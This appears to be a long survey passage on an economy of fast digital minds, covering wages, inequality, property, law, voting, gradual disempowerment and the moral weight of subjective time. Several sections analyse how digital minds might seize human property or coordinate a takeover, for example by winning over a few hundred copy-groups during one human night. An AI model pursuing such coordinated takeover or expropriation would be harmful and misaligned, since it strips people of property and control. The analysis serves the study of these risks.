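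Barnett adds land to his formula as a fixed input. If land accounts for a tenth of production, a thousandfold increase in both labour and machines cuts wages in half, and a millionfold increase cuts them to a quarter. He thinks better technology can make up for this for many years, but not forever. Even 1 per cent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century.

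Digital minds could compete with humans for farmland, since solar panels there could power them. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels averaging 20 watts per square metre would supply 40 kilowatts from that area, enough for 2,000 minds as energy-efficient as a human brain. If land were scarce, a person who wanted to eat would have to outbid all of them. Today's chips need about 14 megawatts to emulate one person, so a single mind running on them would need the cropland of 350 people, and a farmer could easily outbid it. Developers would also build on deserts before using good farmland.

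None of this depends directly on speed, but rapid growth could make Barnett's long run arrive much sooner. An economy that doubled every month would reach the limit set by sunlight in little more than a year.

### Jobs that might last

Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on law. In the same way, digital minds might leave some work to people even if they were better at everything.

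A lawyer hires a secretary to type because her own time is limited. If she could run another copy of herself for $2 an hour, she would have the copy type unless the secretary charged less per page. Barnett makes the general point that comparative advantage implies both sides gain from trade, but doesn't guarantee that either gains enough to live on. Restrepo adds that when one trading partner is large enough, it can make both goods itself and set their relative price. He thinks people would keep some supplementary work, but only because it paid too little to be worth automating.

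Physical work might last longer. Running a mind at 1,000 times human speed doesn't make a bathroom any quicker to tile, so a tiler can earn up to the cost of a robot body plus a mind running at about human speed. Until robots are cheap and skilful, physical workers could even gain from automation elsewhere. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model this up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In their model, AI replaces or assists workers only in cognitive jobs, each task goes to whichever of labour or capital is cheaper, and different tasks are poor substitutes for each other. In the most extreme of three scenarios, AI does nearly half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. Compared with a world without AI, cognitive workers then earn 11.5 per cent less, while workers in all other jobs earn 34 per cent more. Nearly one in five cognitive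 workers is unemployed. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so it doesn't show how long the gains for other workers would last.

History also suggests that wages can rise during automation. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) seek to explain why real wages grew between 1954 and 2019 while labour's share of income fell. But people were still necessary for production throughout those years. In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek expects wages to rise until automation reaches some threshold and then collapse. The earlier paper *AGI Scenarios* explains the underlying model, which ranks tasks by complexity and lets machines do ever harder ones. As long as some tasks need people, greater machine output makes those tasks more valuable because human labour is scarce. That scarcity disappears once machines can do every task.

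People could then move to other work only if they had time to retrain. If the economy doubled every month, it would double 24 times during a two-year course, and the job the course prepared them for might no longer exist by the end. An em running at 1,000 times human speed could finish the same course in under 18 hours.

The most durable jobs might be those where customers want a human. Restrepo doubts that many customers would insist on one. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from seeing a far better AI doctor for lack of a human touch. The example is convincing for medicine, where parents want the child to get well, but less so for a wedding singer or a priest, where people may care as much about who does the work as about the result. If they do, no amount of computing can replace the person, and Restrepo's first assumption fails.

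Hanson's 2001 paper allows for such jobs. If people always spent a fixed share of their income on human service, perhaps for status, wages would rise with the economy again, and the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18. But fast minds would be poor customers because a haircut that takes a human half an hour would feel like three weeks to an em at k = 1,000. Most customers would have to be other humans. Few could pay out of wages, so these jobs would depend on how much property humans still owned.

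### Retiring on a small share

Hanson expects all humans to retire at once when ems become cheap. He expects them to be rich collectively, because they would start out owning all the capital. Caplan rejects Hanson's growth forecast but agrees on Econlib that biological humans could keep living far above subsistence while wages fell to subsistence level for people and machines alike. Whether anyone would respect their property is a separate, political question.

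A small share of a large economy can be worth a lot. If humans' share of income fell to a thousandth during a year in which the economy grew 4,096-fold, their total income would still be about four times what the whole world produces today. They would also have somewhere to live at first. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, ems crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

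Owning something at the start of the boom matters most. The table shows what $10,000 would be worth one year later if returns matched growth and the investor spent none of it.

| When the person invests $10,000 | Value at the end of the first year |
|---|---|
| At the start | $41 million |
| 3 months later | $5.1 million |
| 6 months later | $640,000 |
| 9 months later | $80,000 |

Someone who waited six months would need to invest 64 times as much to catch up, and would have to find the money without a decent wage.

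Being slower might help humans keep their share of wealth. For an em running at 1,000 times human speed, an investment that doubles every month grows by only about 0.8 per cent per subjective year. If ems are as impatient as people and experience the wait in subjective time, they have little reason to save, whereas a human would only have to wait a month to double her money. Many ems would also have nothing left to save after paying for their hardware. Humans would lose this advantage if em companies or families of copies made long-term plans and reinvested their profits.

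Money is also a misleading measure of wealth if land prices rise with the economy. A human whose savings grew a thousandfold while farmland prices grew four thousandfold could buy more of everything factories make, but only a quarter as much land.

### People who own nothing

Many people have no savings to invest. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of American households owns 1 per cent of the shares held by the public. About half of its wealth is in property, mostly homes the households live in, and an ordinary house is a bad investment in an automated economy because it makes nothing that a robot factory needs. For the price of the median American house, an investor could instead buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

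Hanson says that people with no assets, insurance or sharing arrangements would run out of money and starve. He recommends making such arrangements beforehand, but expects that only some places will.

In principle, giving everyone shares would be cheap if done early. Giving every person on Earth $100 of shares at the start of the boom would cost about $800 billion, less than 1 per cent of a year's world output. A year later, each person's shares would be worth about $410,000. The hard part would be getting through the first few months, when the shares would still be worth very little and people without wages would have a strong reason to sell them.

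Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) argues that compensating workers would be a modest problem if AI made the economy grow by 5 to 15 per cent a year, but a very difficult one if growth stayed ordinary while labour's share of income fell sharply. If the economy grew by 10 per cent a year for a decade while labour's share fell from 60 to 30 per cent, total wages would still rise by about 30 per cent. At 2 per cent growth with no change in labour's share, they would rise by 22 per cent. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI, but labour's share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Total wages hardly change, while capital income is 81.4 per cent higher, according to The State of AI.

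Trammell and Patel worry more about the long run. They assume machines can make every product, or a substitute people readily accept, and that capital is abundant. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of capital. Until now, heavy saving by the rich has lowered the return on capital and raised wages, because more machines per worker made workers scarcer. Once machines do the work too, this check on inequality disappears. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return (0 means everyone has the same income, and 1 means one person has it all). The highest on record for any country is 0.63. If the rich saved more or earned higher returns, inequality would keep growing.

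Their main remedy is a progressive tax on capital, which requires countries to cooperate because investors can move their money. They imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries who puts all new investment into the one with the lower tax. At 5 per cent interest, the low-tax country would hold twice as much of that capital as the other after about a decade. At 100 per cent, this would take less than a year. If capital doubled every month, it would take about 18 days, and most parliaments need longer than that to pass a budget.

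### Slow investors and fast ones

Trammell and Patel's argument is about cheap machine labour, as are the models of Restrepo, Barnett, and Korinek and colleagues. Hanson's 2001 model counts machines but doesn't include how fast they think. Not treating speed separately is reasonable for wages, which depend on the product N × k. Even in *The Age of Em*, where speed matters for much else, Hanson says faster ems should not make the economy grow much faster. But the models leave out what happens when slow owners trade with fast ones.

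Suppose a retired teacher offers to sell a share for $100 and goes to lunch. News then arrives that makes the share worth $110. In the first 30 seconds, a trader running at 1,000 times human speed has more than eight subjective hours to study the news. The trader then buys her share and gains $10. If the news is bad, nobody buys at $100 and she bears the loss. Reason's reviewer similarly expects "wilier ems" to outcompete humans and soon end their comfortable retirement.

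The teacher can avoid most of this by holding an index fund instead of trading. A fund that owns a slice of every listed company earns the average return before costs, however clever the other traders are. She could also pay a digital mind to invest for her. Trammell and Patel expect that everyone with the same budget will eventually be able to buy equally good AI advice. That would help humans in general more than it would help the teacher, since richer investors have larger budgets.

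An index fund can't buy companies that aren't publicly traded. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today, and they expect it to keep rising. A reader commenting on their essay argues that rapid change would create new kinds of capital faster than any index could include them, that AIs would know about them first, and that humans' share would fall to roughly zero.

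How quickly that happened would depend on the gap in returns. If human savings doubled every five weeks while the economy doubled every month, humans' share would fall to a third of its starting level after one year and a ninth after two. Their savings would still have grown almost two millionfold by then, so they could buy vastly more computing than before. But if land prices had kept pace with the economy, they could afford only a ninth as much land.

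## Could biological humans keep political power and legal protection?

A pension fund has value only while courts and governments enforce its claims. People who could no longer earn a wage might live very well on such claims, but they would depend on the stability of a society that could go through several revolutions in a single year.

### Five hundred upheavals

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept their historical frequency, but on digital rather than biological timescales, a biological human would have to survive an implausibly large number of them to reach old age.

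Suppose a digital society has one upheaval for every 100 years that its members live through. At k = 1,000, those 100 years take about five weeks, so there would be ten upheavals in a calendar year and 500 in fifty years. If a biological human had a 1 per cent chance of losing everything she owned in each one, her chance of keeping it through all 500 would be 0.7 per cent. To give her a 90 per cent chance, the risk in each upheaval would have to be below one in 4,700. Alternatively, upheavals could become rarer, but for her to face only one per calendar century, the digital society would have to go 100,000 subjective years between them, nearly twenty times as long as people have had writing.

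The figure of one per century is only illustrative. Switzerland has had no war or revolution at home since 1848, while someone born in Warsaw in 1910 could have lived under at least five political orders by 1990.

Political upheavals might speed up along with minds, depending on what causes the upheaval. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change, and internal rebellion among the past sources of instability. Rebellion consists largely of forming grievances, persuading others and planning in secret, all of which fast minds would do quickly. Digital rulers need not die of old age, but Hanson expects a mind to become inflexible after a century or two of subjective time. At k = 1,000, that could mean new leaders every five to ten weeks.

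An invasion is normally slow because an army needs weapons, fuel and time to move, but an attacker might not need an army. Bostrom and Shulman point out that massacring a human population destroys a country's production, while someone who hacks a digital population can replace it and keep the computers running.

Let s be the share of upheavals whose causes keep to the calendar. At one upheaval per century, the number per calendar year is

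0.01 × (s + (1 − s)k)

If s is 90 per cent, k = 1,000 still gives about 50 upheavals in fifty years, and even if s is 99 per cent, it gives five or six. Slow steps hold back a research project much more, because the project has to wait for all of them, whereas a society can fall to whichever danger arrives first. Physical limits would matter more if every upheaval included a slow step. If every war required three months of building weapons first, there could be at most four wars a year, or 200 in fifty years.

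Some upheavals among digital minds might hardly affect biological humans. A coup inside a data centre might not affect a farmer in Kenya unless the new rulers cancelled shares held by her pension fund. But people who lived on investments in the digital economy would have a stake in most of its conflicts.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections", which a digital society might enforce with AIs built to uphold treaties and laws permanently. Protecting humans might require only a small share of resources. They suggest that digital minds would make total resources so large that people given 0.01 per cent could find the outcome at least 90 per cent as desirable as owning everything.

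### Why fast minds might leave people's property alone

Hanson thinks digital minds would have selfish reasons to respect human property. In *Prefer law to values*, on Overcoming Bias, he compared a future full of superior robots to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. She needs the locals to leave her savings alone, but they don't have to share her values. He thought she would be safest if they settled disputes with her under the same law they used among themselves.

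In *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares biological humans to today's pensioners. Workers don't kill pensioners and take their homes, partly because they have social ties to them and partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on. An em can't expect to become a biological human, but it can expect to retire to a slow speed and be similarly vulnerable. Hanson (2016) therefore counts slow retired ems as allies who would help humans keep em society stable, in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*.

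Grace was at first sceptical that law could protect humans from uncaring AI, but partly changed her mind. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed. Anyone who wants to break the promise has to recruit a majority without being reported, and each new recruit makes discovery more likely. If they succeeded, the winners would belong to a smaller group that had shown it was willing to rob minorities, and any of them could be next. These obstacles might restrain even minds that felt no kindness, because neither depends on it.

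A simple calculation shows when the precedent would be enough. Suppose that humans own a share h of all wealth, and that digital minds seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. The seizure also adds a probability p that each of them will later lose everything in the same way. On average, a digital mind gains only if

h > p

If humans owned a thousandth of all wealth, digital minds that robbed them would expect to lose overall if doing so added more than a one in a thousand chance of being robbed themselves later. If humans owned 90 per cent, robbing them would be worthwhile unless the added risk was above 90 per cent. Humans would therefore be in most danger early on, when digital minds had become powerful but humans still owned most things. As the human share shrank, there would be less reason to rob them, although scarce land might remain tempting.

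The argument fails if p is close to zero, which Grace explains could happen when an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else. Robbing them then looks like a special case, and the robbers needn't fear that it will be repeated. She therefore thinks it would be dangerous to give humans and robots separate legal systems, and safer to have many kinds of robots and robot-human mixtures. Slow em retirees would also blur the line between humans and robots, but a new line could form between fast and slow minds. Hanson expects speeds to cluster, so the fast might decide to rob everyone slow, whether human or em.

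The number of independent groups also matters. Grace notes that three agents who together hold half of all power could organize a takeover more easily than millions could. Hanson expects trillions of ems, but he expects most to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, and copies of the same person to trust each other more than family members do. Ems planning a takeover might therefore need to win over a few hundred groups instead of half a trillion individuals. At k = 1,000, they would have about 11 subjective months to do this during one eight-hour night of human sleep.

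### Owners who lost their power

History offers some support for Hanson. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that the other 49 American states could change the constitution and would easily win a war to seize Alaska's wealth, worth about $1 trillion, but they don't because investors everywhere would then fear for their own property. He also notes that the British did not confiscate all property in India, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948.

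The later history of the Indian princes is less reassuring. They gave up their states in return for annual payments that the 1950 constitution guaranteed, but Parliament abolished the payments in 1971. If a digital government at k = 1,000 kept its promises for the same 21 years of its own time, the promises would last less than eight calendar days.

England's monasteries were rich landowners and easy to distinguish from other landowners. Henry VIII closed them between 1536 and 1540 and took their estates. Other landowners did not rise up to defend property rights, and many of them bought the land. The Cherokee were also easy to distinguish from other landowners. They had treaties with the American government and had taken up modern farming, but the government still drove them from their land in the 1830s. Guive argues that this harmed Americans too, because other tribes found it harder to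 trust their offers and later wars were worse. Even so, the settlers' own titles remained secure, and the Cherokee did not get their land back.

Guive accepts that the argument would fail if one AI became stronger than everyone else combined, if AIs could coordinate far better than humans, or if they agreed to recognize property rights only for AIs. He expects a gradual transition to make these outcomes less likely, because many kinds of AI would become part of companies and markets that humans also use. But during a ten-year transition, minds at k = 1,000 would have 10,000 subjective years to build their own institutions.

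The argument also assumes that digital minds have property to lose, which Caplan doubts. He writes on Econlib that most people and their legal systems would not see ems as human, and that a large majority of ems would probably be slaves in effect. An enslaved em would have no reason to protect property law. Hanson replies that slavery is possible but would bring little profit when free ems already work for subsistence wages.

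Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits, as corporations can, so that both sides gain from keeping the peace. Guive supports such rights, but says that their version assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. If so, it would give humans little protection against minds that could do the same work more cheaply, while the fear of setting a precedent doesn't depend on human labour.

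Even if humans kept their property, they would have only what the law already gave them. Grace's *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are* compares the gains from trading with the world economy to those from a world economy run mainly to please you. She thinks shared values would be far better in principle, but Hanson argues that shared laws may be easier to get.

If the em era lasted only a year or two, as Hanson expects, there would be ten to twenty upheavals instead of 500. If each carried a 1 per cent risk of losing her property, a person would have an 82 to 90 per cent chance of keeping it until the era ended. But she might live another fifty years, and Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that he doesn't know what would come after the em era. In 2016 he thought wars and revolutions among ems were probably the main long-run danger to humans. So if his argument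 about property law is right, deliberate robbery is less likely, but the risk that Bostrom and Shulman describe remains.

### Law on two clocks

A society with both kinds of mind would have to decide whether its laws measure time by the calendar or by how much time a mind experiences. The table shows what happens to some familiar legal periods, most from English law, if digital minds run at 1,000 times human speed.

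| Legal period | On the calendar, a digital mind experiences | In digital time, a human gets |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year term of office | 4,000 years | 35 hours |
| One-year appeal | 1,000 years | 8.8 hours |
| Six years to sue over a broken contract | 6,000 years | 2.2 days |
| 30 days' notice | 82 years | 43 minutes |
| 24 hours in police custody without charge | 2.7 years | 86 seconds |
| Ten-year prison sentence | 10,000 years | 3.7 days |

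Courts could use digital time for disputes between digital minds, with digital judges who worked just as fast. Disputes between digital minds and biological humans are harder. If the lawyer's copy sued a human client, the client would need weeks to find a lawyer and prepare a defence. The copy could slow down or pause to avoid experiencing a thousand years of litigation, but its colleagues would live through those years without it.

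Contracts would also need to specify whose time they use. A human landlord might consider a ten-year lease ordinary, but it would bind a digital tenant running 1,000 times faster for 10,000 subjective years, far longer than any human state has lasted. If the lease instead ran for ten years of the tenant's subjective time, it would end in less than four days for the landlord.

Time limits on lawsuits exist partly because memories fade and witnesses disappear. Digital minds could keep much better evidence. *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, suggests that courts could consult an archived copy of an em from just before an event to find out what the em knew and intended. Time limits also let people stop worrying about old claims, and this would become more pressing, since few ems would want to answer for a contract they broke 5,000 years ago, even if the records were perfect.

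Much of the law depends on what a "reasonable person" would do or expect. *Rules* predicts that this person is likely to be an em. If so, courts might expect everyone to read a contract in seconds. A human who took four hours would keep the other side waiting more than five subjective months, and a judge might decide that the offer had lapsed. Humans could therefore lose many of their rights in practice, even if no law removed them.

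Prison sentences show most clearly that the law cannot rely on a single clock. In 2013, after a couple in England received life sentences for murdering a four-year-old boy, the philosopher Rebecca Roache discussed in *Enhanced punishment* how technology might make sentences more severe. She described uploading a criminal's mind and running it a million times faster, so that it served a 1,000-year sentence in eight and a half hours. A few more hours would provide centuries of rehabilitation. She seriously doubted that philosophers would ever settle whether the upload was the same person as the criminal, and she later added a note saying that she did not advocate the methods.

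A commenter objected that deliberately causing such distress would be psychological torture. Another, writing about longer lifespans, pointed out that new technology could make an old sentence much harsher than the judge intended. Similarly, if a digital prisoner serving ten calendar years were moved to faster hardware, a guard could make him experience 10,000 years by changing a setting.

A prison sentence also protects the public, and it protects biological humans only for as long as it lasts in calendar time. An offender who served ten subjective years at k = 1,000 would be free in less than four days, when his human victim might still be in hospital. A court could instead protect the public for ten calendar years by locking up a digital offender and running him at a thousandth of human speed, but he would experience less than four days in prison. Hanson expects em law to rely less on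 prison than human law does.

### One mind, one vote

Copying would cause problems for elections even if everyone agreed on the length of a term. *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion started by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, includes the question of what would happen to "one person, one vote" when a person can be copied repeatedly. At $2 an hour for each digital mind, a campaign could run 50 million copies of its most loyal supporter for an hour on polling day for $100 million. Bostrom and Shulman think that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change its voting rule or regulate the creation of minds. They also suggest that a state might limit the political power of illegal copies to remove the incentive to make them.

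One proposal in *Ideas wanted* is to make new copies wait before they can vote, as children do. If the wait were 18 years of the copy's own time, a copy at k = 1,000 would qualify in less than a week. If it were 18 calendar years, the copy would wait 18,000 subjective years.

Another proposal is for each voter to share a single vote with any copies, so that copying never changes the total. This would keep humans formally in charge. If a trillion ems were all copies of a thousand people, they would share a thousand votes, and a small town could outvote them. But the ems would run the economy, and having almost no say in government would give them a strong reason to overthrow it.

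A third contributor asked whether an em at ten times human speed should get ten votes, since it would experience a four-year term as 40 years. This argument concerns how long each voter has to live under a government and doesn't settle whether fast minds have a greater moral claim. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly and weighting votes by speed would be feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring.

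Suppose someone owns enough hardware to run one mind at 1,000 times human speed. If each mind gets one vote, the owner can get 1,000 votes by running 1,000 copies at human speed instead. With enough memory, the owner could run a million copies at a thousandth of human speed and get a million votes. If votes are proportional to the subjective years each mind experiences, all three arrangements are worth 1,000 votes, so making copies gains the owner no votes. However, officials would have to check how fast every mind was running.

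Votes would then follow computing power, which people can buy. Another contributor to *Ideas wanted* objected that the rule would therefore give more power to the rich. It would also leave humans with little voting power. In a country of 50 million human voters and one million digital minds at k = 1,000, humans would have 98 per cent of the votes if they were counted by head, but less than 5 per cent if they were weighted by subjective time.

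Speed-weighted voting would also weaken the allies that Hanson hopes humans will have. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* compares slow em retirees to members of AARP, the American lobby for older people, who have disproportionate political influence. But an em that retired to a thousandth of human speed would have only a millionth of the votes of a working em at k = 1,000. It would also have little subjective time to defend itself. The review describes a hypothetical retiree whose data centre is destroyed in a fast war after the retiree has experienced a couple of minutes.

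### States that no longer need people

Voting may matter less than the reasons governments have for respecting voters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve people largely because they need people to pay taxes, do the work, staff the offices and fight the wars. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders. If AI took over these roles, people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power or any government passing a law against them.

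A government that relies on income tax has a reason to educate its people and keep them healthy. If 95 per cent of its revenue came from AI companies, it could lose every human taxpayer and still keep nearly all of it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources. They say these states can more easily ignore most citizens because they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

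Japan's samurai show what can happen to a group that the state no longer needs. The government began conscripting commoners in 1873, so it no longer depended on hereditary warriors. Three years later, it replaced their stipends with bonds that paid most of them much less.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might be richer and safer than ever, with efficient services, but have almost no influence over their governments. In the absolute case, they might be unable to afford food or protect their basic freedoms. The three steps from work to taxes to political influence would operate even if AI thought at human speed, but speed would make it harder for people to respond. During a two-day protest, a government of minds at k = 1,000 would have about five and a half subjective years to plan its response.

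Kulveit and colleagues warn that if AI wrote and interpreted legislation, the result might be so complex that humans could hardly deal with it directly. Speed could also make the law too large for people to follow. Britain's Parliament passes roughly 30 acts a year, and a digital parliament working 1,000 times faster would pass about 80 a day. People could ask an AI to summarize them, but they would then depend on the AI to know what their rights were.

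The *Book Review* describes a possible end to such a process, in which companies replace their workers, managers and shareholders with software, then sell only to other companies run the same way. The economy would keep growing, but no person would be left in it as a worker, investor or customer.

Governments already protect many people who contribute little in taxes or labour, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities, so usefulness isn't the only thing that matters. But this is weak evidence about a world where no biological human is useful, because pensioners have votes and their children do much of the work. Grace similarly argues that society's restraint from robbing the elderly can't show how well law alone would protect them, because most people also care about them.

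*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms behind gradual disempowerment, arguing that these scenarios assume, sometimes implicitly, uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose their influence. This is a weakness if progress still depends on human consent at some stage. People who noticed that they were losing control could stop approving power stations or go on strike while their labour was still needed. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies and states that held back would lose out to those that didn't, and that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. The time people had to act would then depend largely on how long they remained necessary.

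*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts the argument and proposes taxing AI use before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. In support, it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries whose citizens have little say in government, so they are better examples of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

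A tax on AI would also make the state more dependent on AI for its revenue, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear. It could pay for people's living costs, but it wouldn't give the government a new reason to listen to them. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and its voters kept control of the money, which suggests that the order of events matters. People would similarly need to secure their rights before digital minds supplied most of the revenue. If the economy doubled every month, it would be about a thousand times larger after ten months, when a government elected at the start of the boom would still be in its first year.

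## Does a mind that runs faster have a greater moral claim?

Suppose a computer runs a digital person through the same happy year twice, once at human speed, which takes a calendar year, and once about 974 times faster, which takes nine hours. The person has the same experiences in the same order both times. Is the nine-hour run worth as much as the year-long one?

If a year of happy experience run in nine hours is worth a full year of happiness, a mind at that speed could gain nearly a thousand years of happiness in one calendar year, and humans would find it hard to justify denying it hardware and electricity. If the run is worth only nine hours of happiness, speed gives the mind no special claim.

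### A thousand good years in one

Shulman and Bostrom measure the benefit of a longer life in subjective time, so by their measure each of the two runs is worth a year. In a later paper, they add that running a computation in half the time produces the same amount and quality of experience, while running it twice produces twice as much experience.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky turned the idea into the principle that, where the length of an experience matters in itself, its subjective length is what counts. They acknowledge that they don't argue for it. In one of their examples, a fast AI and a human are both in pain. If the AI runs at 1,000 times human speed, each minute of delay gives it another 17 subjective hours of pain, so the principle suggests helping it first. They also distinguish subjective time from a person's sense of time. Someone on cocaine may feel that more time has passed, although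 their brain's basic computations probably run at about the usual rate.

A digital mind that can run faster could use money to buy more subjective time. At the $2 an hour assumed for the lawyer's copy, a subjective year costs about $17,500, so $1 million buys 57 years, and the mind could live them all in one calendar year. A rich human can buy comfort and better doctors but can't experience more than one year of life in a calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom point out that these gains go to minds that already exist, which matters to people who believe that morality is about making people happy and gives no reason to create more happy people.

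### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources, such as a dollar or a kilowatt-hour. Such a being need not have a higher moral status than a human. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined "utility monsters" that gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists speed as one of nine ways a digital mind could have a stronger moral claim than a human. A digital mind might also cost less to support, feel pleasure more intensely than any human can, or have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as wanting there to be at least fourteen stars. Digital minds could still have very strong claims even if speed made no moral difference.

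If everyone followed a simple utilitarian rule, humans would have to give all their resources to the super-beneficiaries and die out once they were no longer useful. Most moral theories reject this, but any welfare office trying to do the most good with its budget would still put cheap digital minds first.

Humans could argue that they deserve special treatment because people owe more to members of their own community. But a digital colleague may belong to that community more than a human stranger abroad does, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They prefer the compromise that leaves humans 0.01 per cent of resources, by which a utilitarian would lose almost nothing. They compare humans under this compromise to other minorities that societies protect at some expense, including elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal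 family.

### What is felt duration?

Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that how long a pain feels makes no difference in itself to how bad it is. He starts by distinguishing felt duration from judged duration. If a woman is in pain for six minutes but always believes it lasted five, her mistake doesn't make the pain less bad. So if subjective duration matters, it has to be part of the experience and not just a belief about it.

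Psychologists have mostly studied how long people judge an interval to last, though there is evidence that this differs from how quickly time seems to pass. In experiments with tones lasting up to half a minute, people's sense of how quickly time was passing was unrelated to their estimates of how long the tones lasted.

Digital minds are harder to study because a fast emulation in a fast virtual world would presumably find its pace of life normal. Mogensen therefore considers two theories of what changes in a person's mind when time seems to slow down, and asks whether the normal level of whatever changes might differ between minds.

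The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain how long an event feels by how fast a person thinks during it. On their theory, people in danger think faster and notice how much thinking fits between one outside event and the next. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour reported that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds.

Mogensen finds this plausible as an explanation of the feeling but sees no reason why it should make pain worse. Racing thoughts might make someone panic, which could make the pain more intense. But if the intensity stays the same, he thinks the speed of the person's other thoughts relative to outside events is irrelevant. He also doubts that amounts of thought in very different minds can be measured in a common unit, any more than electric charge in a wire and water in a pipe can. Without a common unit, it would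 be hard to compare a person with a bee, but much less of a problem to compare a person with her emulation, since they have the same thoughts.

### Counting frames

The other theory holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer if it takes up more of them. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century biologist Karl Ernst von Baer, and the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme defends a modern version.

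There is some evidence that people perceive the world in frames. People watching a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films. In one experiment, people watched a stream of lines with small sideways shifts. Shifts in opposite directions cancelled each other out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. But when there were three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were closer together. This suggests that the brain combines what it sees within fixed windows of time.

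Mogensen objects to the idea, which may seem obvious, that more frames of pain mean more pain. He argues that a mind with continuous experience also seems possible. If such a mind has one unbroken frame whenever it is awake, counting frames would imply that eight hours of pain are no worse for it than one second.

He then considers whether extra frames might be bad because they let a person feel brief peaks of pain that would otherwise blur into an average. If badness is the square of intensity, a pain that alternates evenly between 2 and 8 has an average badness of 34, while a steady pain of 5 has a badness of 25. But a pain that never varies has no peaks, so this can't explain why extra frames would make it worse.

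A more general explanation assumes that people are unconscious between frames. If each moment of pain lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, then pain fills x/(x + y) of the time. Faster frames could squeeze out the gaps, but pain can never fill more than all of the time. So the pain can become worse by at most a factor of

1 + y/x

If conscious moments of 10 milliseconds alternated with unconscious gaps of 30, a pain could become at most four times worse, however fast the mind ran. For a pain to become a thousand times worse, people would have to be conscious for no more than a thousandth of their waking lives, or about 58 seconds in a 16-hour day.

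Nobody knows what x and y are, or whether the gaps exist. Mogensen also knows of no reason why the moments of pain should keep their length when the frames speed up. In an emulation that simply ran faster, the moments and gaps would presumably shrink together, and the factor would be 1. Even if the explanation worked, it would support the view that clock time is what matters, because the pain would be worse only because it filled more of that time.

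### Simone at different speeds

Many people believe in subjective time because of cases like the happy year. In Mogensen's version, probes record all the activity in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Engineers then use the recording to simulate her whole life several times. Some runs take decades and others less than an hour, but each creates a new person who has exactly Simone's experiences. It seems natural to say that all these lives feel equally good, and subjective time would explain why.

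One argument for that conclusion is that no copy could tell which run she was in. Mogensen asks what it means to be unable to tell experiences apart when they last different lengths of time. Comparing them requires deciding which moment of one life corresponds to which moment of the other. Matching moments by the clock would pair Simone's childhood with a fast copy's old age, and she could easily tell those apart. Matching them by subjective time would assume the conclusion.

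Under a more neutral test, two experiences are indistinguishable if their moments can be paired so that the subject can't tell the members of any pair apart. Mogensen's counterexample is a mind that feels one constant pain and remembers only the last few milliseconds. It exists for one second in one case and two seconds in another. If we pair each time t in the short pain with 2t in the long one, the mind can't tell the paired moments apart, yet the two-second pain is surely worse. So two experiences can be indistinguishable in this sense without being equally bad.

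This refutes the general rule, but a defender of subjective time can accept the example. Most people will picture the two-second mind doing twice as much processing, and in that case its pain also lasts longer in subjective time. To resemble Simone's copies, it would have to do the same processing at half the speed, and then its pain is not obviously worse.

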